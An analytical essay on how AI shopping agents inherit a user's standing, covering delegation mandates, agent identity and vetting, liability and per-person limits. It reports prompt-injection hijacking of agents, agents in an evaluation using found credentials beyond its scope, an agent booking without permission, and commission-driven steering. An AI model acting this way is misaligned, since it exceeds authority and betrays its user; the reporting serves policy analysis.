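The last row matters most for Ruth. She approved a limit, and the agent stayed within it, but she never approved the specific basket. If she had been awake, she could have reviewed and signed the final basket, and her signature would have failed to verify if the price later changed. European payment rules already work this way for many online payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the authentication code, as Gervais points out in *What proof of human presence must mean*.

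A shop that knew Ruth's ceiling was $200 might raise its price to that amount. AP2 reduces this risk by putting the ceiling in the payment mandate, which the shop doesn't usually need to see. But AP2 also lets one company play several roles, so a shop that processes its own payments might well see the ceiling.

AP2 protects less well against reuse. Under the specification, an agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another until it learns that the earlier purchase failed. An agent that broke this rule could buy two pairs in separate orders, each within the limit. It is odd to rely on the agent to follow the rule, since AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A prudent credential provider would keep its own record of the mandates it has already honoured.

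If Ruth disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what each party saw. AP2 leaves it to others to decide who has to pay, but these records could improve her legal position. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the use of her password is evidence against her, whatever the agent bought. A signed mandate is stronger evidence that she authorized a purchase within its terms, but it also gives her good evidence that a $400 order outside those terms wasn't hers.

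### Authority that can only shrink

Ruth can buy anything in the shop, change her delivery address, return goods and close her account, but her agent may only buy one item from one shop, for at most $200, within one hour. In a well-designed system, whoever holds authority can pass on all or part of it, but never more. If the agent hands the purchase to another agent after forty minutes, that agent can spend at most $200 and must finish within the remaining twenty minutes.

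South and colleagues proposed an early design of this kind for AI agents in 2025. They extended OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and records what the agent may do. For purchases, AP2 and Verifiable Intent have largely superseded that general token by specifying exactly how to express an item, a price range or a list of shops, and who must check each one.

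For other tasks, no single standard has taken its place. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* mentions several candidates, including one that lets software request more detailed permissions and one meant to narrow authority at each step along a chain of people and agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that identity infrastructure cannot yet provide the detailed control expected for agent systems.

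Helpers can overspend even when no agent passes on more authority than it has. Suppose Ruth's agent hires two helpers and authorizes each to spend $200. Neither has more authority than the agent had, but together they can spend $400. Unlike permission to read a page, permission to spend money can't be copied harmlessly because it gets used up, so somebody has to keep a running total. When one AP2 mandate covers repeated purchases, AP2 requires whoever checks it to add up the earlier ones, but the current version doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

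A narrow credential also restricts only what an agent can do with that credential. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authority may gain more by finding abandoned passwords or exploiting a security flaw. Biometric Update reports that during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents found working credentials for the AI company Hugging Face, shared the access information among themselves, and got into systems outside the evaluation. Ruth's $200 limit would not stop her agent from using a password she had left in an email.

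### Which of these is inheritance?

Ruth could avoid all these protocols by giving the agent her password. The shop would then see only Ruth's login, and if she later denied placing an order, nobody could easily tell whether she, her agent or a thief had placed it.

Many people appear to share their passwords with agents anyway, and NIST describes this as a common pattern. Vouched, a company that sells tools for identifying agents, says that agents account for between 0.5% and 16% of traffic to its customers' sites and are logging in with people's usernames and passwords, according to Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*. The range is very wide, and Vouched benefits from alarm about agents, but the practice is easy to explain because a password works at almost every site today without anyone's cooperation.

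It also gives the agent something much like inherited standing. Ruth's agent pays the price she would pay and waits in the same queue. If the shop allows one pair per account, the agent's purchase automatically counts toward her limit. A signed mandate doesn't guarantee any of this, because the shop can see that an agent is calling and can charge it more or refuse to serve it.

Web Bot Auth makes it particularly easy for sites to refuse agents. Lee notes that Cloudflare's own remote browser signs its requests and always gets a bot score of 1, which marks traffic as automated. Cloudflare also planned to let its larger customers set one rule for all signed agents, which a site could use to block every agent that has identified itself honestly.

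The same visibility can help agents get into online shops. Cloudflare has said it will offer a rule that admits every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, even at a shop that blocks most other bots. A shop that wants agents' business but fears fraud probably needs something like this. But it makes Ruth's standing depend partly on whether her operator has registered with a card network, and registering may be hard for a small developer or for someone who runs their own agent.

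Even so, sharing a password isn't really inheritance, because inherited standing covers only what the principal delegated, and a password gives the agent access to the whole account. The equal treatment also lasts only as long as the shop mistakes the agent for the customer. The shop hasn't accepted that customers may send agents, and it may block this one once it can detect agents.

Signed delegation accurately states what an agent may do, but a shop can still reject the delegation. It therefore provides the evidence an inheritance rule would need without establishing the rule itself. Paper powers of attorney had a similar weakness. A daughter who presented one at her father's bank revealed that she wasn't the customer, and some banks sent her away. Several US states kept that disclosure but made banks liable for the legal costs of forcing them to accept a valid power of attorney if they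 had refused it without good reason.

The draft AI AGENT Act would similarly let software gain access in exchange for registering. Until a law like it passes, a site that wants agents to sign honestly should say in advance what signed agents will be allowed to do.

### What NIST heard

In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking for advice on a possible project and on how organizations should identify agents, check their credentials and control what they do. NIST received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than building something new. This was an open call rather than a survey, and companies that already sell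 identity products had an obvious reason to respond.

One dissenter fairly objected, in a comment under the August post, that permissions control what an agent can access, but not how it uses that access. Ruth's agent might have permission to read her order history to find her shoe size, and then use what it learns to push her towards a more expensive brand. AP2 has no check that would detect this.

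In the August post, which drew on the responses, NIST is fairly optimistic about companies that run their own agents, because an employer can issue credentials to its staff and their agents and keep a list of both. NIST is less optimistic about consumers, because a shop can't control how Ruth's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance is working on agent credentials tied to users' identities, but that work is at an early stage. NIST reports broad agreement that the secure method also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords.

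NIST also warns against agents that run on a person's own computer under her user account, because such an agent can impersonate her and have very broad access. Perplexity's Comet has a similar design, so the Ninth Circuit's August ruling gives operators an incentive to do what NIST advises against. NIST expects local agents to remain in use and recommends confining them to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer.

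In October NIST followed up with ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations with companies and consumers, followed by a practical guide with worked examples.

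### How often should the agent ask?

Identity systems often handle uncertainty by asking the person, which risks the consent exhaustion that NIST has warned about. NIST compares it to an attack on two-step logins in which a thief who has someone's password sends repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks for permission every few minutes can unintentionally wear its user down in the same way.

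Ruth would see fewer prompts if she approved more at once, but each approval would then authorize more. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a course of action before the agent starts. AP2's mandates can do something similar. By combining two examples in its documentation, Ruth could allow a purchase every month for a year, up to $1,000 in total, with a single approval. But that approval would be weak evidence of what she wanted in the eleventh month. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* points out that a consumer's intent is clear when she taps a card but not when an agent acts on an earlier instruction, even if that instruction is only hours or days old.

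Gervais suggests that an agent ask the user to confirm again only when the consequences are serious, such as when an action is hard to reverse, sends money or data outside an organization, or gives the agent more power. Almost every purchase sends money to someone else, so a consumer version would need a spending threshold. He also recommends that records distinguish a fresh confirmation from an action under an earlier mandate. This change would be easy to make, and it would let a shop see whether a customer approved this particular basket or only gave the agent general permission months ago.

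Under AP2, a shop that is unsure whether a basket fits the mandate can make Ruth come back and confirm it. Shops have little reason to limit these prompts, because each one protects the shop against a dispute and only occasionally loses it a sale. If thirty shops reason this way, Ruth gets thirty prompts and reads none of them properly. The screen where she approves mandates is a better place to set a limit, because it could handle requests from all the shops. But AP2 allows the agent's operator to provide that screen, and an operator that earns a commission on each sale may want Ruth to see too few prompts.

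## Is it enough to verify the person, or must the agent be vetted too?

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to book a quiet hotel room in Lisbon for three nights, for no more than $450. The hotel's site verifies her identity and her signed mandate. Her agent then books the room above the nightclub, so the hotel has a booking Ruth didn't want even though both checks were correct.

Inherited standing depends on the agent doing roughly what its principal wants, which these checks can't test. If it does, the hotel can fairly charge Ruth for the room, count it against any limit on her bookings, and close her account if she abuses the site. If it doesn't, the hotel is giving Ruth's standing to an act that isn't really hers. The agent may have made a mistake, somebody else may have taken control of it, or it may have put its operator's interests ahead of Ruth's.

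### Mistakes

The public evidence of agents' mistakes in 2026 is mostly single incidents. In Meta's own tests, for example, Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. Such incidents show that a new agent from a large company can still make expensive errors, but not how often. United warned of unintended purchases but gave no rate either.

Even a low error rate can ruin many tasks that have many steps. If a hotel booking takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete all 20 without an error about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 98%. Actual rates will differ, because an agent may notice an error and correct it, or may misunderstand something at the start and get every later step wrong.

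Ruth makes mistakes too, and no hotel tests her competence before taking her booking. But her mistakes affect only her own bookings, whereas one flaw in an agent can affect everybody who uses it. If an update makes the agent confuse American and European dates, a hotel might receive 300 bookings in one morning for 3 April from people who wanted 4 March. The hotel therefore has a reason to care about the agent's quality that doesn't apply to Ruth's competence.

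### Orders from strangers

A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent will read, such as a web page, a review or an email, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. A language model receives its user's request and the text of the page as one stream of words, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained the problem this way in December 2025, and warned that developers may never eliminate it. So a stranger's hotel review could lead Ruth's agent to pick a different hotel, or to send someone her passport details.

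Defences have improved. In August 2025 Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 cases and reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protection and 11.2% with it. By that November it reported about 1% for a newer model, which it still considered a meaningful risk. Suppose an agent has ten million users, and one in a thousand of them comes across a malicious page each month. At a 1% success rate, attackers would hijack about 100 agents a month, each with a real person's credentials.

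When several agents share a job, an attacker can also reach one of them through another. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes an attack that starts with an agent exposed to outside material and spreads to the agent that coordinates the work, which shows no sign of trouble. Earlier research that he cites found success rates of 40% to 78% against undefended systems. Quadri's own monitoring software detected 89% of 1,200 hostile test inputs and missed about 130. He ran this test himself, using two published attack kits, and real attackers would try to adapt to the software.

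Verifying Ruth does not stop an attacker from hijacking her agent, and it may make the hijack more valuable, because the attacker also gains whatever extra trust a site gives to verified people. Her signed mandate still caps the loss at $450, but if it allows any hotel in Lisbon, the attacker can choose which one gets the money.

### The operator's interests

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar distinguish two kinds of agent by who controls them. Platform agents belong to the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce, or to the firms trying to displace those companies. Agent advocates are controlled by the user and protect her autonomy and choice. The paper predicts that platform agents would increase surveillance, make it harder for users to leave, and entrench the companies that run them. It recommends public access to computing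 power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, open standards that let agents work across services, and regulation to keep platforms from shutting out competitors.

This is mostly a forecast, but operators already have the incentives it describes. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale. It said that products with this checkout got no preference in the results, but that when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked the merchants partly by whether they offered the checkout. That may well have suited shoppers by making it easier to buy, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT steered anyone to a worse deal. But shoppers couldn't check whether the ranking was meant to help them or to earn OpenAI more fees.

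Small differences in commission can add up to a strong temptation for the operator. Suppose one Lisbon hotel pays the operator 15% and a slightly quieter one pays 5%. On a $450 booking, the operator earns $67.50 from the first and $22.50 from the second. Over a million such bookings, favouring the first hotel would earn the operator an extra $45 million, and each guest would have only a slightly noisier stay. Ruth would probably never find out, because she would see a reasonable room within her budget.

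Asking Ruth to approve the purchase helps less than one might expect. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in December 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan, requires the customer to approve each transaction, according to The Paypers' *SEON expands Know Your Agent tools for AI agents*. Ruth could then reject the room above the nightclub if the nightclub appeared on the screen, but she couldn't see that the agent had left out a better hotel.

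Tighter permissions don't solve this problem either, since an agent can be disloyal without exceeding them. The hotel has little reason to check for this disloyalty, and it benefits if it pays the higher commission. (Wu's exception for self-serving operators wouldn't help Ruth, because it protects sites from visits that serve only the operator.) So if anyone vets agents for loyalty to their users, it will probably have to be a regulator or a consumer group.

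### What "know your agent" adds

Banks have long had to check who their customers are, a process called "know your customer" (KYC). "Know your agent" (KYA) is a loose name for proposals that a service also check an agent's identity, operator, principal and authority before dealing with it. Quadri credits the phrase to a 2025 paper by Chaffer about agents on blockchains. The payments industry had taken up the term by January 2026. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) quotes PYMNTS's description of KYA as a way to turn delegated intent into something "that can be verified rather than inferred".

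With this early form of KYA, the hotel could check that Ruth had sent the agent and allowed it to spend $450, but not whether the agent could recognize a quiet room.

KYA-OS, a more detailed specification, goes somewhat further. The identity company Vouched wrote it and in March 2026 gave it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops open standards. It began as an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside data and tools. In *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, Keisner and Hobbs say a service should ask who the agent is, who authorized it, what it may do, and whether anyone can trust it, by which they mean whether it has a record of behaving as it claims to.

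Keisner and Hobbs, who work for Vouched, say that KYA-OS addresses all four questions. But an agent has to present proof for only the first three: its own identifier, a credential for its user, and a signed statement of what the user has delegated to it. They acknowledge that services must still do their own monitoring and defend themselves against abuse, using audit records and reputation. The three failures of faithful service all fall under the fourth question.

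The delegation credential has been compared to a notarized power of attorney, which a title company can accept from an attorney it has never met. The comparison works well for authority, but not for the duty of loyalty, which software doesn't have.

A claim to follow KYA-OS can also mean different things. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes three levels. The first uses existing login standards so that companies can start quickly. The second adds full checks of the delegation and support for revoking it, and the third adds permanent audit records. A hotel at the first level might therefore still accept Ruth's agent the day after she dismisses it.

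Sumsub, an identity-verification company, takes nearly the opposite approach and mainly checks the human. According to Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity*, its system detects automated activity and estimates the risk. In riskier cases, such as a large payout, it can test whether a live person is present. Sumsub's chief technology officer says the company would rather verify the humans behind agents than "blindly trust" the agents. Sumsub claims that the test ensures a real person has authorized the action, but offers no independent evidence.

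A live check should stop some hijacks, since the attacker would need Ruth's face as well as her agent. But it could fail if the hijacked agent told her she was confirming a hotel room while it was sending money abroad. Trust Stamp, another vendor, has a design that handles this better. Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding* explains that the customer gets a separate message with the transaction details, reviews them and confirms with a live selfie. That protects her if the bank, not the agent, supplies the details.

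Other proposals examine the agent itself. A community group at the web standards body W3C plans a format in which agents would disclose their underlying model, owner and software version. Quadri's software keeps a fingerprint of an agent's approved configuration and raises an alert if someone swaps the model or adds a tool. It also keeps a score that falls when the agent misbehaves. These methods could help a hotel notice that an agent it accepted last month has changed, but they wouldn't reveal a bias toward high commissions that the agent had from the start.

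### One assistant with four clients

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind World's proof-of-personhood credential, proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. According to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), it is meant to solve the problem that sites see an intermediary instead of the user. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts the main example, in which a personal assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. One client has her guess passwords at a bank. The bank can see only Ezra, so it bans her, and the other three clients can no longer use the bank through her. A shop with a disputed order has a similar problem because it can't prove which client authorized the purchase.

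Banning all four clients is unfair to three of them. It also conflicts with inheritance, because if each client's standing passes to Ezra while she works for that client, one client's misconduct shouldn't reduce what she may do for another. Banning a software agent can affect many more people. If 100 of an agent's million users are thieves, blocking the agent turns away 999,900 people who have done nothing wrong.

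A site must be able to tell clients apart to sanction only the guilty one. The framework has four levels of identification, and a site would choose one according to the risk.

| Level | What the site receives | What it can do about an abusive user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Act only against the agent as a whole |
| Session | An identifier for one session with one instance of the agent | End that session, though the user can start another |
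| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Limit or block that user on later visits too |
| Unique | A third party's identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Recognize the same person even if she opens a new account |

The hotel might let agents look at prices without asking for anything, but require an account identifier when they book. It could then build a reputation for each user. If Ruth has paid for ten stays, the hotel can trust the eleventh booking even though the request comes from a data centre and looks automated. A user who keeps changing identifiers to avoid having a history would stand out.

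The framework also requires the operator to act against an abusive user when a site reports one, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence that operators do this before it gives them or their agents verified status. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* already says that bots and agents that abuse trust on its network will lose that status. This threat gives operators some reason to comply, since Cloudflare advises most sites to admit verified agents.

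Ezra herself may also be at fault. If she misreads everyone's instructions, banning her clients one by one would punish the people she has let down. A site could often tell who is at fault from the pattern of complaints. Forty bad orders from one client suggest that the client is the problem, but if they come from forty different clients, the problem is more likely Ezra. The site has to identify both the agent and the user to see this pattern, and it has to be able to sanction either one to respond properly.

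*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes Cloudflare's "Intermediation Principle", which holds that the relationship between users and sites, and each party's responsibility for security, should persist when an intermediary comes between them. Under this principle, sites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who sends an agent, as if she had visited the site herself. They should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, "because an Agent can do what no User could".

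Both companies stand to gain from the proposal. Cloudflare's customers are websites, and it would decide which agents count as verified. Tools for Humanity supplies one of the credentials for the highest level. The weakest part of the design may be the account level, because the operator can supply the identifier. An operator that wanted to keep a profitable but abusive customer could give him a new identifier. The hotel would then have to notice the pattern and threaten to block the operator entirely, which is the collective punishment the framework is supposed to avoid.

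The framework is also at an early stage. In November, Rijo noted that the coalition hadn't named its members, and Biometric Update found no timetable for turning the proposal into standards. One part already works for some Cloudflare customers, whose sites can block a scrambled version of one user's ID without blocking the agent's other users. The main proposal covers agents that run on remote machines. The problem is less acute for agents in the user's own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, because they visit sites from the user's computer.

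### Who pays?

Suppose Ruth's agent wires $450 to a fraudster posing as the hotel. The loss could fall on Ruth, the agent's operator, or the site or bank that accepted the instruction.

Many people would blame the operator, according to surveys by companies that sell fraud or identity checks. In October 2026, SEON, which sells KYA tools, asked 2,026 American adults online who should be responsible if an agent completes a fraudulent transaction. Of the 885 who gave an opinion, 65% named the company behind the agent, 14% themselves, 11% the merchant, and 10% their bank or card provider, as The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports. Some coverage presented the 65% as a share of everyone surveyed, but the true share is about 28% because more than half gave no opinion.

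Signicat, a European identity company, commissioned a survey of 4,050 consumers and 450 financial providers in nine European markets in August 2026. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* reports that 43% of the consumers would blame the AI provider for a failed application. A failed application is much milder than a fraud, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The article also reports that 95% of providers plan to support applications that authorized agents start, while only 15% of consumers would trust AI to use their digital identity and 6% would let it open a savings account from start to finish.

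Professionals are divided too. Darwinium's *Dawinium Research Captures Trends Causing an Agentic “Identity Crisis” in Digital Commerce* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 500 professionals on who should be liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Of these, 39% chose the agent's provider, 20% chose the customer, and 15% favoured sharing the cost. These surveys show what people consider fair or expect to happen, but courts may rule differently.

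US law often protects the customer less. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, limits what Ruth can lose through an unauthorized transfer. But that limit generally doesn't apply if she gave the person who made the transfer the means to use her account and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Under the official commentary, this is true even if the person exceeds the authority she gave. If her operator counts as such a person, she bears the loss. If the agent is only her tool, the bank can say that she made the transfer herself.

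Ruth has a better argument if her agent was hijacked. Under the same commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if a thief obtained access to the account through fraud, and Ruth could say the hijacker did this by deceiving her agent. The argument is reasonable, but the drafters were thinking of thieves who deceive people, and a bank would probably contest it.

Other laws rule out some excuses without deciding who pays. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither Ruth nor the operator could blame the agent in California, but each could still blame the other. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate the customer and rejected its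 suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case concerned a company's own software, so it is little help in resolving a dispute between a customer and an outside operator.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is more helpful to injured people. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a purely financial loss such as a $450 wire to a fraudster.

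A sensible rule would put each loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. Ruth should pay if her agent follows her instruction and she regrets the result, because she chose the instruction. The operator should usually pay if the agent departs from a clear instruction or obeys a stranger, because only the operator can test the software against thousands of errands and attacks. The hotel or bank should pay a share if it skipped an easy check, such as confirming a large transfer with the customer.

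Under a British scheme, when a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, the sending and receiving banks each bear half the cost of a covered claim, as The Paypers' *Outseer research finds US age gap on scam liability* explains. A hijacked agent is in much the same position as the deceived person, so both ends of an agent's transaction should also have a reason to prevent fraud. If the operator alone paid, a bank might let suspicious transfers through, and if the bank alone paid, it would have another reason to keep agents out.

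Without such a rule, KYA checks could mainly shift blame. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity says 3-D Secure, the extra check by the card issuer at some online checkouts, has already become mainly a way of shifting liability. A hotel could likewise demand a credential from Ruth's agent so that it could point to her signature later, without using the credential to prevent anything.

### How much vetting can a site fairly ask for?

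Ruth's agent must be vetted before it inherits her standing, because it has a claim to that standing only insofar as it acts for her. A hotel that asks for evidence of this takes nothing away from her, just as a bank takes nothing away from a customer by asking to see a power of attorney. But the hotel can reasonably ask only for evidence that bears on the act in question and on harm to other people. If the agent is bad at finding quiet rooms, Ruth can decide whether to dismiss it, just as she can decide how to book rooms herself.

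The hotel therefore has little reason to do more than limit the number of requests from an agent that only looks up prices. For a booking, the hotel can ask for Ruth's authorization and an account identifier. Before an agent sends money, a bank can ask for much more, including a confirmation from Ruth that doesn't pass through the agent, and proof that the operator tests its software against prompt injection. In a similar example from SEON, a bank lets an agent check a balance freely but verifies the customer again before an unusually large withdrawal.

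Vetting limits inheritance when an agent passes and the site still treats it worse than the person it serves. If the hotel confirms that the agent is competent and that Ruth sent it, but still charges her $20 extra for using it, the charge is a handicap rule. A test that demands more than the risk justifies is also a handicap rule. Amazon, for example, could write a test for outside shopping agents that only its own agent could pass. A store that runs an agent should have to put it through the same test and publish the results.

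Overly demanding tests would also defeat their purpose. Bryan Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's proposal, warns that if well-behaved agents don't get enough access, people will switch to one that "just doesn't follow the rules". Many people already give agents their passwords, so his worry is realistic. A small developer, or someone who runs an agent at home, should be able to pass the basic test without paying for a corporate audit.

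## Do limits per person still work when one person can run many agents?

Vetting agents one at a time doesn't stop Ruth from sending a hundred that all pass. Suppose an email service gives each person three free messages. If it counts agents, Ruth's hundred get 300 messages, but if it counts people, they share three, however many agents she adds. So a per-person limit can work with any number of agents, provided the service can tell which agents belong to the same person and nobody can easily pass for several people.

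Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents, which could post, comment and vote. But the security company Wiz found the site's database exposed, with records of only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, according to its report *Hacking Moltbook*. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short script could have added a million. People could also post under an agent's name, and Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

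The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* treats these figures as a sign of heavy centralization. That is plausible, but an average doesn't show how the agents were distributed among owners. If two or three people had registered a million agents between them, everyone else would have averaged about 30. Also, the 17,000 owners were accounts, not verified people, so the number of people may have been lower.

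Agent owners on Moltbook broke no rule by running many agents, and a site for experimenting with agents may well want them to. But the agents could vote, so an owner with 1,000 agents could give her own post 1,000 votes, and other readers would have thought the post was popular.

### One agent each, or one allowance each

A service could limit each person to one agent, or it could give each person one allowance to share among any number of agents.

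The one-agent rule stops a person from filling a chat room or a queue with her agents. But it limits software much less than it would limit human representatives, because one agent can send a thousand requests at once or start copies that all sign with the same key. The service would still have to count each person's requests or open sessions, and it would then have little reason to count her agents as well.

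The rule would also limit Ruth's choice of agents. She might want one company's agent to book travel, another's to handle insurance, and a third on her own laptop to read her medical letters. If she could use only one of them at a given service, she would have to choose an operator whose agent does all of these tasks and trust it with all of her information. Small developers of specialized agents would lose out to the few companies able to offer such an agent.

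With a shared allowance, Ruth can keep all three agents, but one can use up what another needs. An agent that looks for weekend bargains might use her one promotional fare before the agent that handles her travel can book the flight to her sister's wedding. She could prevent this herself by dividing the allowance in advance or by making one agent ask before it uses anything rationed. That is a nuisance, but she can't do anything about a rule that bars her second agent.

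### From personhood credentials to AgentKit

Adler and colleagues set out the basis for counting this way in August 2024. Their personhood credentials rely on AI systems being unable to pass for people offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer checks people at least partly offline, for example by examining a physical document, and gives each a credential that software can't forge. A service can then set a limit per credential. Adler and colleagues argue that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys are too easy to collect in bulk to serve this purpose.

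Adler and colleagues wanted the credentials partly to expose agents that lie about whom they serve, and didn't endorse a particular design. World, which was already scanning irises when the paper appeared, has since built a version for agents called AgentKit. It released the beta on 17 March 2026, when it had nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

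Ruth first has to enrol by visiting an Orb, a device that scans her irises to confirm that she is a unique human. She then gets a World ID, which she keeps in an app on her phone. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes enrolment as a one-time check.

Ruth then registers her agent. The agent has a crypto wallet, which is basically a private key and a public address. She enters a command that includes the public address and approves it in the World app. This adds the address to AgentBook, a public register on World's blockchain, and links it to an anonymous identifier for her. She does this once for each wallet and can register as many as she likes.

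The agent can now show a site that a person is behind it. According to World's instructions for agents, reproduced in SkillsMP's *Using AgentKit as an Agent*, the site answers the agent's request with "402 Payment Required", an old and little-used web status code. The x402 payment protocol, from Coinbase and Cloudflare, is built on that status code. The reply gives a price and a challenge made up of the site's name, a single-use code and the time. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's key and sends it back. By default the challenge expires after five minutes.

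The site checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds Ruth's identifier. If the site offers a free trial, it then checks whether that identifier has any free uses left. If it does, the agent gets what it asked for. If it doesn't, or if the agent isn't registered, the agent can pay through x402 in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

Exa's *World AgentKit* describes a working example. Exa, a search company, gives each verified human 100 free searches and 100 free requests for page contents a month, shared across all the agents she backs. Exa doesn't tell the agents how much is left, so if Ruth's research agent uses all the free searches by the second of the month, her travel agent will find out only when Exa asks it to pay. Exa could fix this easily by reporting the balance. AgentLair (2026), a small email service for agents, offers three free emails per human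 and keeps a counter for each person.

Each site keeps its own count. As Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained* notes, developers supply the database that records how often each person has used their service. Ruth therefore gets a separate allowance at every site that offers one.

AgentKit doesn't always impose a limit per person. A site can choose a "free" mode, in which agents with a human behind them never pay, or a "discount" mode, in which they pay less. Only the free trial limits each person to a fixed number of uses. Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers, gives a paying agent a better browser if its wallet is in AgentBook. This check confirms that a person is behind the agent but doesn't limit how many of these browsers that person can run.

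In June 2026, World demonstrated a per-person limit by selling 500 "Human in the Loop" hats, one per verified human. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, and Unchained reports that running extra agents gave nobody extra eligibility. Buyers in four countries took all 500. This shows that counting people rather than agents works when people cooperate. But a promotional hat is probably not worth much to a reseller, so the sale was a weak test of whether the system could stop someone determined to cheat.

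### Why payment alone isn't enough

Charging for each request is a simpler way to discourage spam and requires no iris scan. x402 lets an agent pay a small amount without opening an account, and it handled 100 million payments in its first six months, according to DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*. The engineer interviewed there argues that payments create friction but can't ensure that each account belongs to a different person. He has a product to promote, but he is right, because anyone can create a new wallet for free and fund it from an old one.

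Suppose a theatre sells tickets for $80, one per wallet, and they resell for $200. To discourage hoarding, it adds a $1 fee to each purchase made by an agent. A reseller with 300 wallets pays $300 in fees and still makes $119 on each ticket, or $35,700 in total. A fee would stop him only if it were at least $120, but fans would then pay the theatre at least $200 per ticket, so they would save nothing compared with buying from him.

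Adler and colleagues make the same objection to paid barriers in general, arguing that fees burden people with low incomes most and are too low to stop the most profitable abuse. Asking for a credit card without charging it doesn't work well either, since people can get virtual card numbers.

Payment works well where the seller can supply more to anyone who pays. If one person sends a million paid searches to Exa, other customers needn't lose anything, because Exa can buy more servers with the money. The theatre, however, can't add seats for everyone willing to pay. The engineer suggests that high-demand sales such as tickets need both a price and proof of a unique human. That seems right, because the price would cover the cost of the seats and the proof would let the theatre limit how many each person gets.

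### When it pays to rent a person

A per-person limit gives people a reason to use other people's credentials. If each person gets three free emails, someone who rents 50 credentials can send 150 more.

Let m be the number of credentials he rents, r the rent for each, and k the number of uses that each one allows. Each use is worth v to him and costs him c to carry out, including anything he pays the seller. His profit is

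m[k(v − c) − r].

Renting therefore pays when the rent and running costs total less than the value of the allowance, or r + kc < kv. This condition doesn't depend on how many credentials he rents. If one is worth renting, so are 50, until he runs out of willing people or his resales push down the price.

Renting credentials for their free emails is pointless. Suppose a paid email costs one cent. A free email is then worth at most a cent to him, because he could buy another for that price, so 150 of them are worth at most $1.50. Even with no running costs, he would lose money if he paid more than three cents per credential. By letting people buy more at a low price, x402 makes other people's free allowances hardly worth renting, which may be the most useful thing it does for a per-person limit.

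There is no such option with the tickets. A rented credential lets the reseller buy one more ticket for $80. If handling costs him $5, he makes $115 before rent. At a rent of $30, he keeps $85 per ticket, and 50 credentials earn him $4,250 from one show.

A credential that works at many sites is worth the total it brings in across them. If Exa's requests were worth a cent each, its monthly allowance would be worth $2, and someone who bought a credential outright for $30 would recover the money in 15 months. If ten services made similar offers, it would take six weeks. So the incentive to cheat grows as more sites adopt the same credential, even if each site's allowance is small.

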